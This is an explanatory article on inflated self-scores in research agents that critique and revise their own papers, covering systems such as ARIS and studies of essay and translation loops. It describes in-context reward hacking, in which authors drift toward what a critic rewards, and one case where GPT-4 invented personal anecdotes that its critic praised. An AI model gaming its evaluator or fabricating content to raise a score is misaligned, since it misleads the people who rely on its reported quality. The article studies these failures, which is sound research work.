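# Inflated self-evaluation in research agents that review and revise their own work

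## What is a self-refinement loop in a research agent?

A research agent is a program built around a large language model that does some or all of the work of a research project, from searching the literature and proposing an idea to running experiments and writing the paper. People use the term loosely. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, a survey, notes that it has been applied to literature-review generators, full-paper pipelines and tools that only revise manuscripts. Many of these agents contain a self-refinement loop, a cycle in which a model produces work, criticises it and revises it without changing the model's weights (the numerical parameters set during training). The loop has two roles, which one model may play. The author writes and revises, and the critic gives feedback and usually a score. A same-model critic runs on the same underlying model as the author, usually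 with a different prompt.

The scores reported by these loops tend to rise. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026), which presents an open-source set of instructions and tools for running machine-learning research with commercial coding agents, describes a single overnight run on one paper. In about eight hours, the system completed four rounds of review and revision, launched more than 20 GPU experiments and removed claims that the evidence did not support, while the critic's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. By default, ARIS uses a Claude model and a GPT model for the separate roles of author and critic, and the ARIS project page attributes its scores to GPT-5.4.

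A rise of 2.5 points could mean that the research improved or that the drafts drifted toward whatever this critic scores highly. Part of the rise could also be noise, since a language model can score the same text differently on different occasions. The round-by-round record does not show which explanation is right. According to the README file of ARIS's *Auto-claude-code-research-in-sleep*, the scores after each revision were 6.5, 6.8, 7.0 and 7.5. The score rose in the second round, when a key claim failed to reproduce, and again in the third, when a study over many random seeds refuted the paper's main claim of improvement. A good critic might raise the score in both cases because a paper is better without a false claim, but a critic that rewards any responsive revision might do the same.

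There is also some doubt about what the author changed. The project page gives the same scores but lists different changes (softened claims, renamed notation, a formatting pass). That list closely matches the one in the README for another run, on a theory paper, so somebody has probably mixed up the two.

The pattern seen in ARIS also appears in *HLER* (2026), a pipeline for empirical economics. Over 12 completed runs, its critic's scores averaged 4.8 for first drafts, 5.9 for first revisions and 6.3 for final drafts. Clarity scores rose by 2.1 points on average, and novelty scores by only 0.3.

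### The algorithm

Current loops follow a pattern that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out for much smaller tasks, such as writing a line of dialogue or speeding up a short program. One model M does everything, under three different prompts. Write x for the task, y for a version of the work, f for feedback, and ‖ for joining texts end to end. Then:

- first draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
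- feedback: fₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
- revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ f₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fₜ)

Feedback and revision alternate until a stopping condition is met, which may be a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or a signal in the feedback, such as a score. The method returns the last version. In one example, the first draft is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revision uses that formula.

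In the original design, the revision prompt contains the whole history, so that the model can avoid repeating earlier mistakes, while the feedback prompt contains only the task and the current version. Many later systems dropped this arrangement, as ARIS did for a time. Madaan and colleagues measured gains on most of their tasks by human preference or automatic tests, but almost none in mathematics.

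A research agent usually adds an explicit score and a rule for rejecting bad revisions. The general form is:

1. The author drafts a first version.
2. The critic reads the current version and returns comments and a score, often from 1 to 10.
3. The author revises in response to the comments.
4. The loop accepts the revision or goes back to the earlier version, usually by comparing scores.
5. The loop stops when the score passes a threshold, when the critic has no more objections, or when the budget runs out. Otherwise it returns to the critique.

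The rules for accepting revisions and stopping strongly affect how a final score should be interpreted. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026), a system for bioinformatics, runs 60 iterations by default and stores a revision as its new best only if the overall score improves, or if the overall score ties and the targeted dimension improves without loss elsewhere. The best recorded score therefore cannot fall, even if the paper gets worse. ARIS stops once the score passes 6 and the author has resolved all critical items, or after four rounds. Its overnight run reached 6.5 after one revision but continued for three more rounds, so either critical items remained open or the user had changed the settings.

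*EviGraph* (2026) uses a critic and a separate claim check instead of a threshold score. The critic lists faults in the writing, each tied to an exact span of the draft. The system releases a paper only when that list is empty and the claim check has traced every substantive claim to its source. If a blocking fault remains after the last retry, the system returns "Incomplete" instead of a paper.

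### Where the loop sits and what the critic sees

Some loops refine the research idea before any experiment is run. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) had a model propose research ideas, refine them over several rounds of reflection and rate them for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. ARIS has a similar stage that refines a proposal until it scores 9, for up to five rounds.

Other systems run the critic between experiments. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a critic reads the accumulated findings at set intervals, and its comments shape the next query to the data. The system switches the critic off during exploratory rounds. It also has a model write a new critic prompt for each project, for example one that stresses causal rigour in an epidemiology task or novelty in a search for mechanisms.

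The most familiar self-refinement loop revises the manuscript. *ScientistTwo* (2026) simulates peer review with a critic that scores the draft on the ICLR conference's scale. Another agent then revises the text and tables using the review and supplementary findings, and the same critic scores the result. *APRES* (2026) uses a narrower loop, which instructs the model to change only the presentation, not the experimental results, and carries the best-scoring version into the next round. Such a loop can achieve real improvement only in presentation, since no new evidence can enter. ARIS has both types of loop. skills.sh's *Auto Paper Improvement Loop*, a copy of one set of ARIS's instructions, describes a loop for improving the writing and contrasts it with the loop behind the overnight run, which can also launch experiments.

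Self-refinement loops also differ in what the critic may read, and Yang and colleagues separate two settings, access and memory. Access determines whether the critic sees only the manuscript, the manuscript with its result files, or the whole code repository. The code, logs and result files behind a paper are its run records, and a critic without them cannot check a reported number against the output that produced it. Memory determines whether the critic sees earlier drafts, reviews and scores. A fresh-context critic sees only the current version. A critic with memory can check whether the author fixed what it asked for, but it also carries its earlier judgements into the new review.

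The ARIS developers have changed how the critic's conversation carries over between rounds. In an early copy of the loop's instructions, skills.sh's *Auto Review Loop*, the critic stays in one continuous conversation. From the second round on, the author begins by listing what it has done since the last review, then supplies new results and asks for a new score. The developers have since made a fresh conversation a hard rule. According to the project page, the continuing conversation inflated scores from 3 to 8 in one real run because narrative built up over the rounds. That is an anecdote, with no outside score for the paper in question. It is unclear from the accounts of the 5.0 to 7.5 run which arrangement it used.

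Copies of the instructions also differ on what the critic sees. Yang and colleagues want the author to pass on only file paths and an objective, because a critic that reads the author's summary ends up judging the summary instead of the work. In another copy, *Auto-claude-code-research-in-sleep auto-review-loop*, the author controls what the critic sees by default. The critic opens the repository itself only in the strictest setting, "nightmare".

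### The critic's job in four systems

In The AI Scientist, the reviewer that produces the published scores is mostly outside the loop. The author model reflects on each section once while writing it and once more at the end, without giving a numerical score. A separate reviewer based on GPT-4o then scores the finished paper under NeurIPS guidelines. Lu and colleagues tried four author models, including GPT-4o, so the author and reviewer shared a model in only one of the four set-ups. The design allows reviews to inform later ideas, but in the reported runs the system generated its ideas without waiting for reviews. The author model had rated the idea behind one sample paper 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty. The reviewer gave the finished paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection.

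In the second version, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the critic also judges experiments. The system explores a branching tree of experiments, and a language model compares the branches on their metrics, training behaviour and plots, then picks the one that the next stage builds on. A model that can read images inspects the figures, and if it finds a misleading plot or a missing legend, the system marks that experiment as faulty. A lenient critic here would change which experiments the paper contains, as well as misjudge the paper. The system writes the manuscript in a single pass, followed by a separate reflection stage.

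*Agent Laboratory* (2025) is the most open about directing the writing model toward a high review score. Its paper-writing prompt describes the model as a PhD student whose goal was to "get high scores from the reviewers". The system borrows its reviewer prompt from The AI Scientist. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which builds on *Agent Laboratory*, describes using reward functions based on language models to guide both its code-writing and paper-writing components.

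Although "reward" usually suggests training, Agent Laboratory does no training. *CycleResearcher* (2024) trains a model to write papers, using scores from a second model, CycleReviewer, that imitates peer review. These scores are the reward in repeated rounds of preference training, which adjusts the first model's weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. *CycleResearcher* reports that the trained model's papers scored 5.36 in simulated review, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers.

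An error in the critic spreads differently in a self-refinement loop than in training. After training, a habit that the critic rewards is part of the model and appears in every later paper. In a self-refinement loop, the weights stay fixed, and the score can act only through the text that the author reads and the versions that the loop keeps. The effect ends with the session unless the agent has saved its notes. Within the session, though, the pressure to raise the score can be much the same as in training. When revision without any training raises a critic's score but not the quality it is meant to measure, this is called in-context reward hacking.

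### Inflation and inflation growth

A self-score is the score that the loop's own critic gives the work, even if the critic and the author are different models. The 7.5 in the ARIS run is a self-score, for example, although a GPT model was judging a Claude model's work. A reference score is a score for the same work from a judge outside the loop. That judge may be a human expert, a test, or a held-out judge (one whose feedback and scores the author never sees).

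Inflation is the self-score minus the reference score, measured on the same scale. Inflation growth is the increase in inflation from the first version to a later one. If sₜ is the self-score of version t and rₜ its reference score, then inflation is Iₜ = sₜ − rₜ and inflation growth is Gₜ = Iₜ − I₀. It follows that

sₜ − s₀ = (rₜ − r₀) + Gₜ

In words, the rise that a loop reports is the improvement an outside judge would find plus the growth in the critic's leniency.

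In an invented example, two loops each go through four rounds of review, one for the first draft and one for each of three revisions, and report identical self-scores.

| Version | Self-score in both loops | Reference score, loop A | Inflation, loop A | Reference score, loop B | Inflation, loop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Revision 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
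| Revision 2 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Revision 3 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

The critic in loop A scores 1.5 points too high throughout, so inflation does not grow and the whole reported gain of 2.5 points is real. The critic in loop B starts out accurate but becomes more lenient, so only 1.0 point of the same reported gain is real. The final papers have the same quality and the same inflation in both loops, so an evaluator also needs a reference score for the first draft to tell the loops apart.

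The requirement that every round be scored on the same scale is easy to break. ARIS advertises a rise from 4 to 8.5 in a second run, on a theory paper. The README shows that the critic scored the content at 4, 6 and 7, then in the last round scored the formatting, which went from 5 to 8.5. The 8.5 is therefore a formatting score, and the content score rose 3 points, not 4.5.

Noise also complicates the sum, because both scores vary from one reading to the next. Some systems reduce this noise by averaging. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) combines five independent reviews into one assessment. The accounts of the overnight ARIS run give only one score per round, so a step such as 6.8 to 7.0 may be only noise. They also give no reference scores, so the 2.5-point gain could be any mix of improvement and inflation growth. Yang and colleagues decline to generalise from the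 run and warn that a loop can overfit to its critic's preferences. As future work, they propose a controlled comparison with at least 12 drafts, five pairings of author and critic, and three blinded raters.

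## Why can a self-score rise when the work does not improve?

A self-score reflects the quality of the work, but two other things also affect it. For version t of a paper, write

sₜ = qₜ + pₜ + eₜ

where q is quality, p is critic preference and e is noise. Critic preference covers everything that moves this critic's score without changing the quality of the work, such as confident wording or a note that the author has followed the last review. It takes the same value whenever the critic reads the same material again. Noise changes from one reading to the next and averages zero. If a reference score measured quality exactly, inflation would equal p + e, and inflation growth would equal the change in p plus the change in e.

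Leniency that stays constant across versions does not change p, so it adds nothing to the reported gain. A false gain occurs only if p rises from version to version or the loop selects versions that scored high by chance.

### The best of several noisy scores

Many loops choose between versions, and choosing the one with the highest score can produce a gain from noise alone. Suppose an author writes five versions of equal quality, the critic has no preference among them, and repeated scores of one version have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is on average about 0.58 points above the true level. The first draft's score is right on average, so the loop reports an average gain of about 0.58 points even though all five versions are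 equally good. Noise adds nothing to the average gain if a loop scores each version once and always returns the last one, because noise is as likely to lower the last score as to raise it.

The false gain grows with the number of versions. It averages 0.28 points for two versions, 0.77 for ten and 1.16 for 60, the default number of iterations in Prompt-to-Paper. If the critic scored the winning version again, the gain would on average disappear, because the new score would have its own noise.

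A stopping rule can have a similar effect. If a paper's true level stays at 5.5, the noise is the same, and the loop stops when the score passes 6, each reading has about a 16% chance of passing. Over four rounds, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. ARIS uses this threshold and number of rounds, though its extra condition on critical items makes it harder to stop on a lucky score.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied loops that accept a revision only when the model's own score for it goes up. The accepted self-score therefore cannot fall, so part of any growth in inflation may come from the acceptance rule, even if the critic's leniency toward a given text never changes. The paper defines self-bias as the model's expected score minus the true quality, which excludes noise, but a single score for each version still includes it.

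### How repeatable are AI review scores?

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on an October 2026 University of Auckland study that tested the repeatability of AI review scores. Zongrui Yang and colleagues collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR, with ten runs per paper under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers, compared with percentages in the low thirties for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

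The study is probably *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* by Yang, Li, Wang, Dobbie and Liu, since the lead author's surname, the month and the subject all match. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) cites it as a measurement of run-to-run variability.

A model can score papers fairly consistently and still often fail to give the same paper ten identical scores. If all papers were alike, a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would give ten identical scores to about 54% of them. At 89%, the figure would be about 31%. The Auckland figures are therefore compatible with critics whose scores are usually the same and sometimes differ by a point. In a self-refinement loop, though, a one-point difference can be larger than the gain from a round of revision.

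*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that are easier to convert to a standard deviation. Five language models reviewed 150 ICLR submissions twice under each of several conditions, scoring them from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The two scores for the same paper differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a full review first. If nearly all disagreements were a single step, the standard deviation of one reading would be roughly 0.35 to 0.9, so the 0.5 in the example above is a moderate value. The models ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might change the figures.

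Judges of research agents' work can also vary in their grades from run to run. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of agents on open research problems, had two models grade each submission four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Claude was slightly more consistent on individual items of the marking scheme, but its disagreements between runs fell more often on items that decided the outcome. A submission passes a stage only if it passes every item, so one changed item can change the overall grade. Critics that use a pass-or-fail checklist have the same weakness, because one unstable item can decide whether the revision loop stops.

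A critic can also give highly repeatable scores because it hardly uses its scale. Guo had twenty models review ICLR 2027 submissions on a scale from 1 to 4. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, whereas human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers. Such scores are of little use for judging whether one draft is better than another.

Averaging several reviews reduces noise. For example, averaging five independent readings lowers a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.22. But averaging does not reduce critic preference, which is the same in every reading. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) provides an example from outside self-refinement loops. Models repeated two assessment tasks ten times on 100 samples each, and their answers were largely consistent across runs. Yet taking the majority answer beat a single run in only 14 of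 64 configurations, and the average gain in accuracy was below 0.003. Most of the models' errors evidently recurred in every run.

Scores also shift when the critic model changes, and this shift affects all papers at once. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 placed 62% of 183 randomly drawn submissions on the accept side, while its successor, Opus 5.5, placed only 10% there, and no paper moved up. Scores from before and after such an update are on different scales, even if the prompt is the same.

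### How much of a selected gain is real?

When versions do differ in quality, selecting the highest score picks up some real improvement along with preference and noise. Suppose the author writes several alternative revisions of one draft. Let Δq and Δp be the amounts by which a revision differs from the draft in quality and in critic preference, and let e be the noise in its score. The revision's score then differs from the draft's true level by

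d = Δq + Δp + e

Assume that the three parts are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. For such variables, the expected value of one part, given the sum, is proportional to that part's share of the variance (the square of the standard deviation):

E[Δq | d] = d × var(Δq) / (var(Δq) + var(Δp) + var(e))

This holds for every value of d. Because the loop chooses by score alone, the same fraction applies to the average gain of the revision it keeps. With standard deviations of 0.3 for quality, 0.4 for preference and 0.5 for noise, the variances are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.25, and the real share of the gain is 0.09 / 0.50, or 18%. Preference accounts for 32% and noise for 50%. If the loop keeps the best of five revisions, the average reported gain is 0.82 points, of which 0.15 is real.

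The table shows what happens to this best-of-five example under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Reported gain | Real gain | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts with zero means | 0.82 | 0.15 | 18% |
| The same, with noise removed | 0.58 | 0.21 | 36% |
| Edits raise critic preference by 0.3 on average | 1.12 | 0.15 | 13% |
| Edits raise quality by 0.3 on average | 1.12 | 0.45 | 40% |
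| Quality and preference have a correlation of −0.5 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 8% |

Removing noise makes the reported gain smaller and the real gain larger, because the loop selects better revisions. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining reported gain still comes from preference, and extra rounds do not reduce that share. Each score contains the noise of only one reading, while changes in quality and preference stay in the text and add up over the rounds. As long as selection by score is the only source of improvement, the gains in quality and preference accumulate in the ratio of their variances, here 9 to 16.

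The assumption of zero means is the least realistic, and it can be wrong in either direction. A competent author's edits should improve a paper more often than not, in which case 18% is too pessimistic. But the author also reads the critic's comments before editing, and Agent Laboratory's prompt describes the author as someone whose goal is a high review score. The edits may therefore favor what the critic rewards, which can produce a false gain even without selection. If each revision adds 0.3 points by suiting the critic's preferences without improving the paper, a loop that accepts every revision reports a false gain of 0.9 points after three revisions.

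Quality and preference may also not be independent. Removing an honest caveat, for example, might please a critic but make the paper worse, which gives the two a negative correlation. With the standard deviations used here, selection stops improving the paper when the correlation falls to −0.75. Below that, the loop lowers the paper's average quality while raising its score.

A critic's comments do not always show an author what determines the score. In one of Guo's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of 79 papers in its own reviews. When it rated those critiques again without the scores or the papers, it accepted 28%. Part of the gap comes from information in the paper that the critique leaves out. On a subset of 22 papers, showing the paper again raised acceptance from 36% to 64%, still below the original 82%. Fixing every fault the critic lists may therefore leave much of what determines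 the score unchanged.

### Self-preference and its explanations

When author and critic run on the same model, an obvious candidate for p is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above work of equal quality from others. The three main explanations for why a model scores its own text highly predict different things for a self-refinement loop.

One explanation is that the critic recognises the text as its own and scores it higher for that reason. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued in 2024 that language models both recognise and favour their own output. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested that the preference may instead come from how familiar the text is to the model, as Leysen and colleagues note in their review of this literature. The critic would then favour any text close to what it would have written, including text by a person or another model. The remaining explanation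 is that the output is better, in which case the high score is correct and not a sign of self-preference.

Some experiments bear on self-recognition because they change who the critic is told wrote a text without changing the text itself. According to Leysen and colleagues, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's ratings of a research proposal changed when the prompt attributed the proposal to the judge itself or to a different model. Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model had written the text. This pattern looks more like an effect of a model's reputation than a judge's preference for its own work.

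In a related test, Leysen and colleagues added to each paper a statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and in some versions they named the agent. When asked for a rating alone, Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered its score by 0.07 points for an agent named Claude, 0.16 for ChatGPT and 0.17 for Gemini, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Gemini 3.8 Flash also penalised its own family least, by 0.12 for Gemini, 0.19 for Claude and 0.27 for ChatGPT. But Gemini 3.1 Pro penalised Claude least, and Jev, a decision model from another company, penalised ChatGPT more than the other two. The differences between names are small, and the tests compared each name with the no-AI statement rather than with the other names, so they give at most a hint of favouritism by name.

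Evidence from whole papers is harder to interpret because AI-written and human-written papers can also differ in quality. In *LLM-REVal* (Li and colleagues, 2025, cited by Leysen and colleagues), AI reviewers rated AI-written papers above human-written ones, which could reflect a bias toward AI writing or better papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. AI-assisted reviews appeared especially lenient toward AI-assisted papers, but the effect disappeared once the analysis took paper quality into account.

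Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an analysis of ICLR 2026 by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text. AI-written reviews gave lower scores to papers with more AI-written text, the opposite of what we would expect if AI reviewers favoured such text, but those papers may have been worse. Conference data of this kind also mix many models, so they test whether AI reviewers favour AI text in general, and a critic could still favour text written by the same model.

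The explanations differ most in what they imply for inflation growth. If the author model wrote the first draft, a critic that recognises its own text should be lenient from the start, and the leniency need not grow. If the loop starts from a human draft, self-recognition could cause a jump in inflation when the model first rewrites it, and little change after that. Familiarity could keep increasing, because each revision may replace unusual phrasing with wording that is more predictable to the model. Existing evidence does not show which explanation accounts for most self-preference in reviews of research papers, so a same-model critic is a reason to suspect inflation but does not by itself prove that inflation grows.

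### Shared blind spots

A critic that runs on the same model as the author can overrate a paper without favouring it. Suppose the model has learned a wrong rule about when a statistical test applies. The author misuses the test, and the critic misses the mistake because it relies on the same rule. It would also miss the mistake in another author's paper. This shared blind spot differs from favouritism, where the critic would score the same text lower if it came from someone else.

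Favouritism and blind spots call for different remedies. Hiding who wrote the text may weaken favouritism that depends on the model recognising its own work, but it does not fix blind spots. Using a different model as the critic removes the original model's favouritism toward its own work, but only the blind spots that the new model does not share.

Different models seem to make many of the same errors when they review papers. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared panels of up to eight AI reviewers from different model families with the human reviews of 1,404 conference submissions. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as humans agreed with one another. But a panel of eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and it missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times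 as correlated as those of human reviewers.

Correlated errors limit what a larger panel can achieve. If n reviewers have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative value, not Mueller's estimate), that is about 2.6. The papers reviewed were conference submissions from 2021 to 2025, not output from the reviewing models' own loops, so favouritism toward a model's own drafts is unlikely to explain the pattern. Mueller also tried six remedies, including more varied models and prompts that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

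In a self-refinement loop, blind spots can also affect the revisions. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, suggest that an author and a judge on the same model exploit the same shortcuts. An edit that makes the text worse can look like an improvement to both, so the author makes it and the judge raises the score. Over several rounds, such edits would move the text toward a version that both roles misjudge, producing inflation growth even though the critic's blind spot stays fixed. This is a hypothesis about their results, and it could also apply to two different models wherever their errors overlap.

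### A critic that sees its advice being followed

Inflation may also grow when the critic scores a revision in the same conversation as its earlier review, because its objections and the author's account of the changes are still in its context. The critic may then score how fully the author complied rather than how good the paper now is. A paper with seven of eight requested changes could get a high score even if the changes did little good or the original list missed the main problem.

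This is a hypothesis. The ARIS developers report scores that rose from 3 to 8 in a continuing conversation, which fits it, but real improvement could also explain the rise, since following good advice should make a paper better. The earlier score in the conversation might also affect the next one. Guo cites work by Preiss and Yang (2026) showing that giving an AI reviewer a score changes the evidence it presents in its review. If a critic last gave a 6 and then reads that the author has done everything it asked, its context may contain little to support a lower score.

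Pan and colleagues found more inflation in their essay experiment when the author and judge shared the same history. They suggest that as the shared dialogue grows, the instructions that distinguish the two roles become a smaller part of what each model reads, and both models may come to misread the marking criteria in the same way. This could happen even if the judge does not reward compliance.

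An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the critic an unchanged paper with a message saying that the author has made every requested change. If the score rose by more than it does on an ordinary second reading, the message would account for the extra rise. Giving the critic a revised paper with no account of the revisions would show how much of the usual rise comes from the text.

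## What have studies of same-model self-refinement found?

Two studies from 2024 collected both self-scores and reference scores before and after revision, so they can show whether inflation grew. Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit college essays, and Xu and colleagues tested six models from the same period on translation and two other tasks. In both studies, self-scores rose much more than the quality of the work did. These models are now several generations old, and studies of newer ones have mostly measured only part of the change in inflation.

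### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues began with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model played both author and critic under separate instructions, and neither role was told that the other was a language model. In each of five rounds, the critic commented on the essay, scored it from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, and gave an overall score. The author then rewrote the essay. The author and critic could each see either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings and 92 revision sequences per model.

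Outside the loop, a second copy of the critic also scored each essay with the same rubric, but saw only that essay. Three human raters, from a pool of 23 people with a background in the humanities, scored each essay too. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence, so none could reward an essay for improving.

With GPT-3.5, the critic in the loop scored the original essays about as the humans did. Its scores then rose and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. A copy of GPT-3.5 outside the loop, scoring the same text with the same rubric, stayed close to the human scores throughout. If GPT-3.5 had simply overrated its own prose, the copy should have overrated it too, so the critic's extra leniency must have come from the conversation.

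The result also counts against Pan and colleagues' idea that author and critic exploit the same shortcuts, because a blind spot in the model would have misled the outside copy too. It fits better with their other suggestion, that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric.

The results from the four context settings are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When author and critic saw the same number of previous rounds, the critic's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. This pattern would be strange if the gap came from the critic rewarding obedience to its advice, because a critic that sees three rounds sees more of its advice than a critic that sees one. But each setting had only 23 starting essays, and finding a significant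 gap in one setting but not in another does not prove that the settings differ.

Conventions was the only item on which scores from both GPT-3.5's critic and the humans kept rising. On the others, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few. This is probably because people agree on how to correct a misplaced comma but have no such standard for "vivid detail". In one published sequence, GPT-3.5's critic criticized an essay for lacking vivid sensory description. The author model mostly reworded existing sentences ("The wind was howling so loudly" became "The wind howled loudly"), and the critic then praised the sensory description and raised the score for detail from 5 to 8. Two rounds later, the author model returned an essay that appears unchanged, but the score for detail dropped from 9 to 7, so some of the variation in scores was noise.

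GPT-4 showed less inflation. Its critic scored the intermediate essays higher than human raters did, but the human scores rose toward the end. The published sequence of essays still shows a risk for research agents, because the critic rewarded invented details. The first essay was a list of advice about happiness. When the critic's feedback called for personal anecdotes, GPT-4 as author invented a lonely semester at college. The critic raised the depth score from 7 to 9 and recommended more anecdotes, then also praised the next addition, a best friend called Lisa who was a successful lawyer.

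### Ten rounds of translation

Xu and colleagues measured bias as the average inflation over many texts. For translation, the critic listed errors and subtracted 1 point for each minor one and 5 for each major one, so scores ran from −25 to 0. The main reference score came from BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one, and was converted to the same scale. The tests covered 100 sentences in each of four languages with relatively little training data: Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo.

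As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba examples from before the first revision and after the tenth. The table shows inflation growth, calculated by applying the formula to the average scores.

| Model | Self-score, start and end | Human score, start and end | Reported gain | Real gain | Inflation growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92, −0.52 | −15.0, −15.1 | 6.4 | −0.1 | 6.5 |
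| Gemini | −8.92, −0.72 | −17.3, −18.3 | 8.2 | −1.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61, −0.03 | −22.2, −21.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The paper reports that GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6. However, Gemini's average scores imply a starting bias of about 8.4, which would make its increase 9.2 points rather than 8.0. In either case, almost none of the reported gains were real.

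GPT-3.5 has the smallest inflation growth in the table but by far the worst judgement. It scored its first translations −2.61, while the human scored them −22.2, so its score had little room to rise. Small inflation growth can therefore mean that the critic's scores were already near the top of the scale.

One translation from Yoruba shows how GPT-4's scores diverged from a human's. The original sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats developing diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human scored it −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but the rats still developed diabetes. The human scored the last version −11 again, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

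Some of this may come from selection rather than growing leniency. The loop kept only revisions that raised the self-score, so a single reading that missed a major error could permanently add 5 points. Another experiment in the same paper shows how much selection can increase bias without any revision. Three open models each wrote several translations of a sentence and picked the one they scored highest. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, the bias of LLaMA2-7B's chosen translations rose from 8.75 to 20.9, and the other two models' bias also grew. Scoring the accepted translations again would have separated the noise from the critic's stable preferences, but the paper reports no such test.

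Selection may also explain why the translation and essay experiments appear to conflict. In the translation experiment, inflation grew even though the critic saw only the latest version and feedback, not a long shared history. The essay loop accepted every revision, so the shared conversation was the likelier cause of inflation there.

The human check was limited to one annotator, 50 examples and one language pair, but BLEURT scores support its finding. They also showed no improvement in GPT-4's and Gemini's translations over ten rounds, while the models' self-scores rose.

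### When does self-correction work?

Researchers disagree about whether language models can correct themselves at all. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported that self-refinement improved results on most of their tasks. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues) found that models struggled to fix their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction in general tasks. It found good results with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on some tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

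One of Xu and colleagues' tasks looks like such an exception. The task was to write a text containing about 30 given words, and GPT-3.5 included them all in about 2% of its first attempts. This rose to about 20% by the fifth round, because a missing word is easy to spot. Even so, the model's estimate of its progress was well above the true figure, and the real gains then stopped.

In a translation experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own criticism with feedback from InstructScore, an evaluation model that could see the correct translation. InstructScore identified the location, type and severity of errors without giving the corrections. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini then all improved over five rounds, as measured by BLEURT, with less bias. In the sentence about the mice, GPT-4 got the meaning right after two revisions. The models could often repair a translation when given a description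 of its errors. A research agent rarely has a critic that has seen the right answer, though a failing test can provide similar feedback on code.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also found that newer models improved little when they revised without feedback and much more when told what they had missed. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems in subjects from law to mathematics and let each model revise its answers over five turns. GPT-4.1 marked the answers against a checklist of about ten items per problem, and an answer passed only if it met every item. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%. When the feedback named the items they had failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7% and GPT-5 reached 79.0%.

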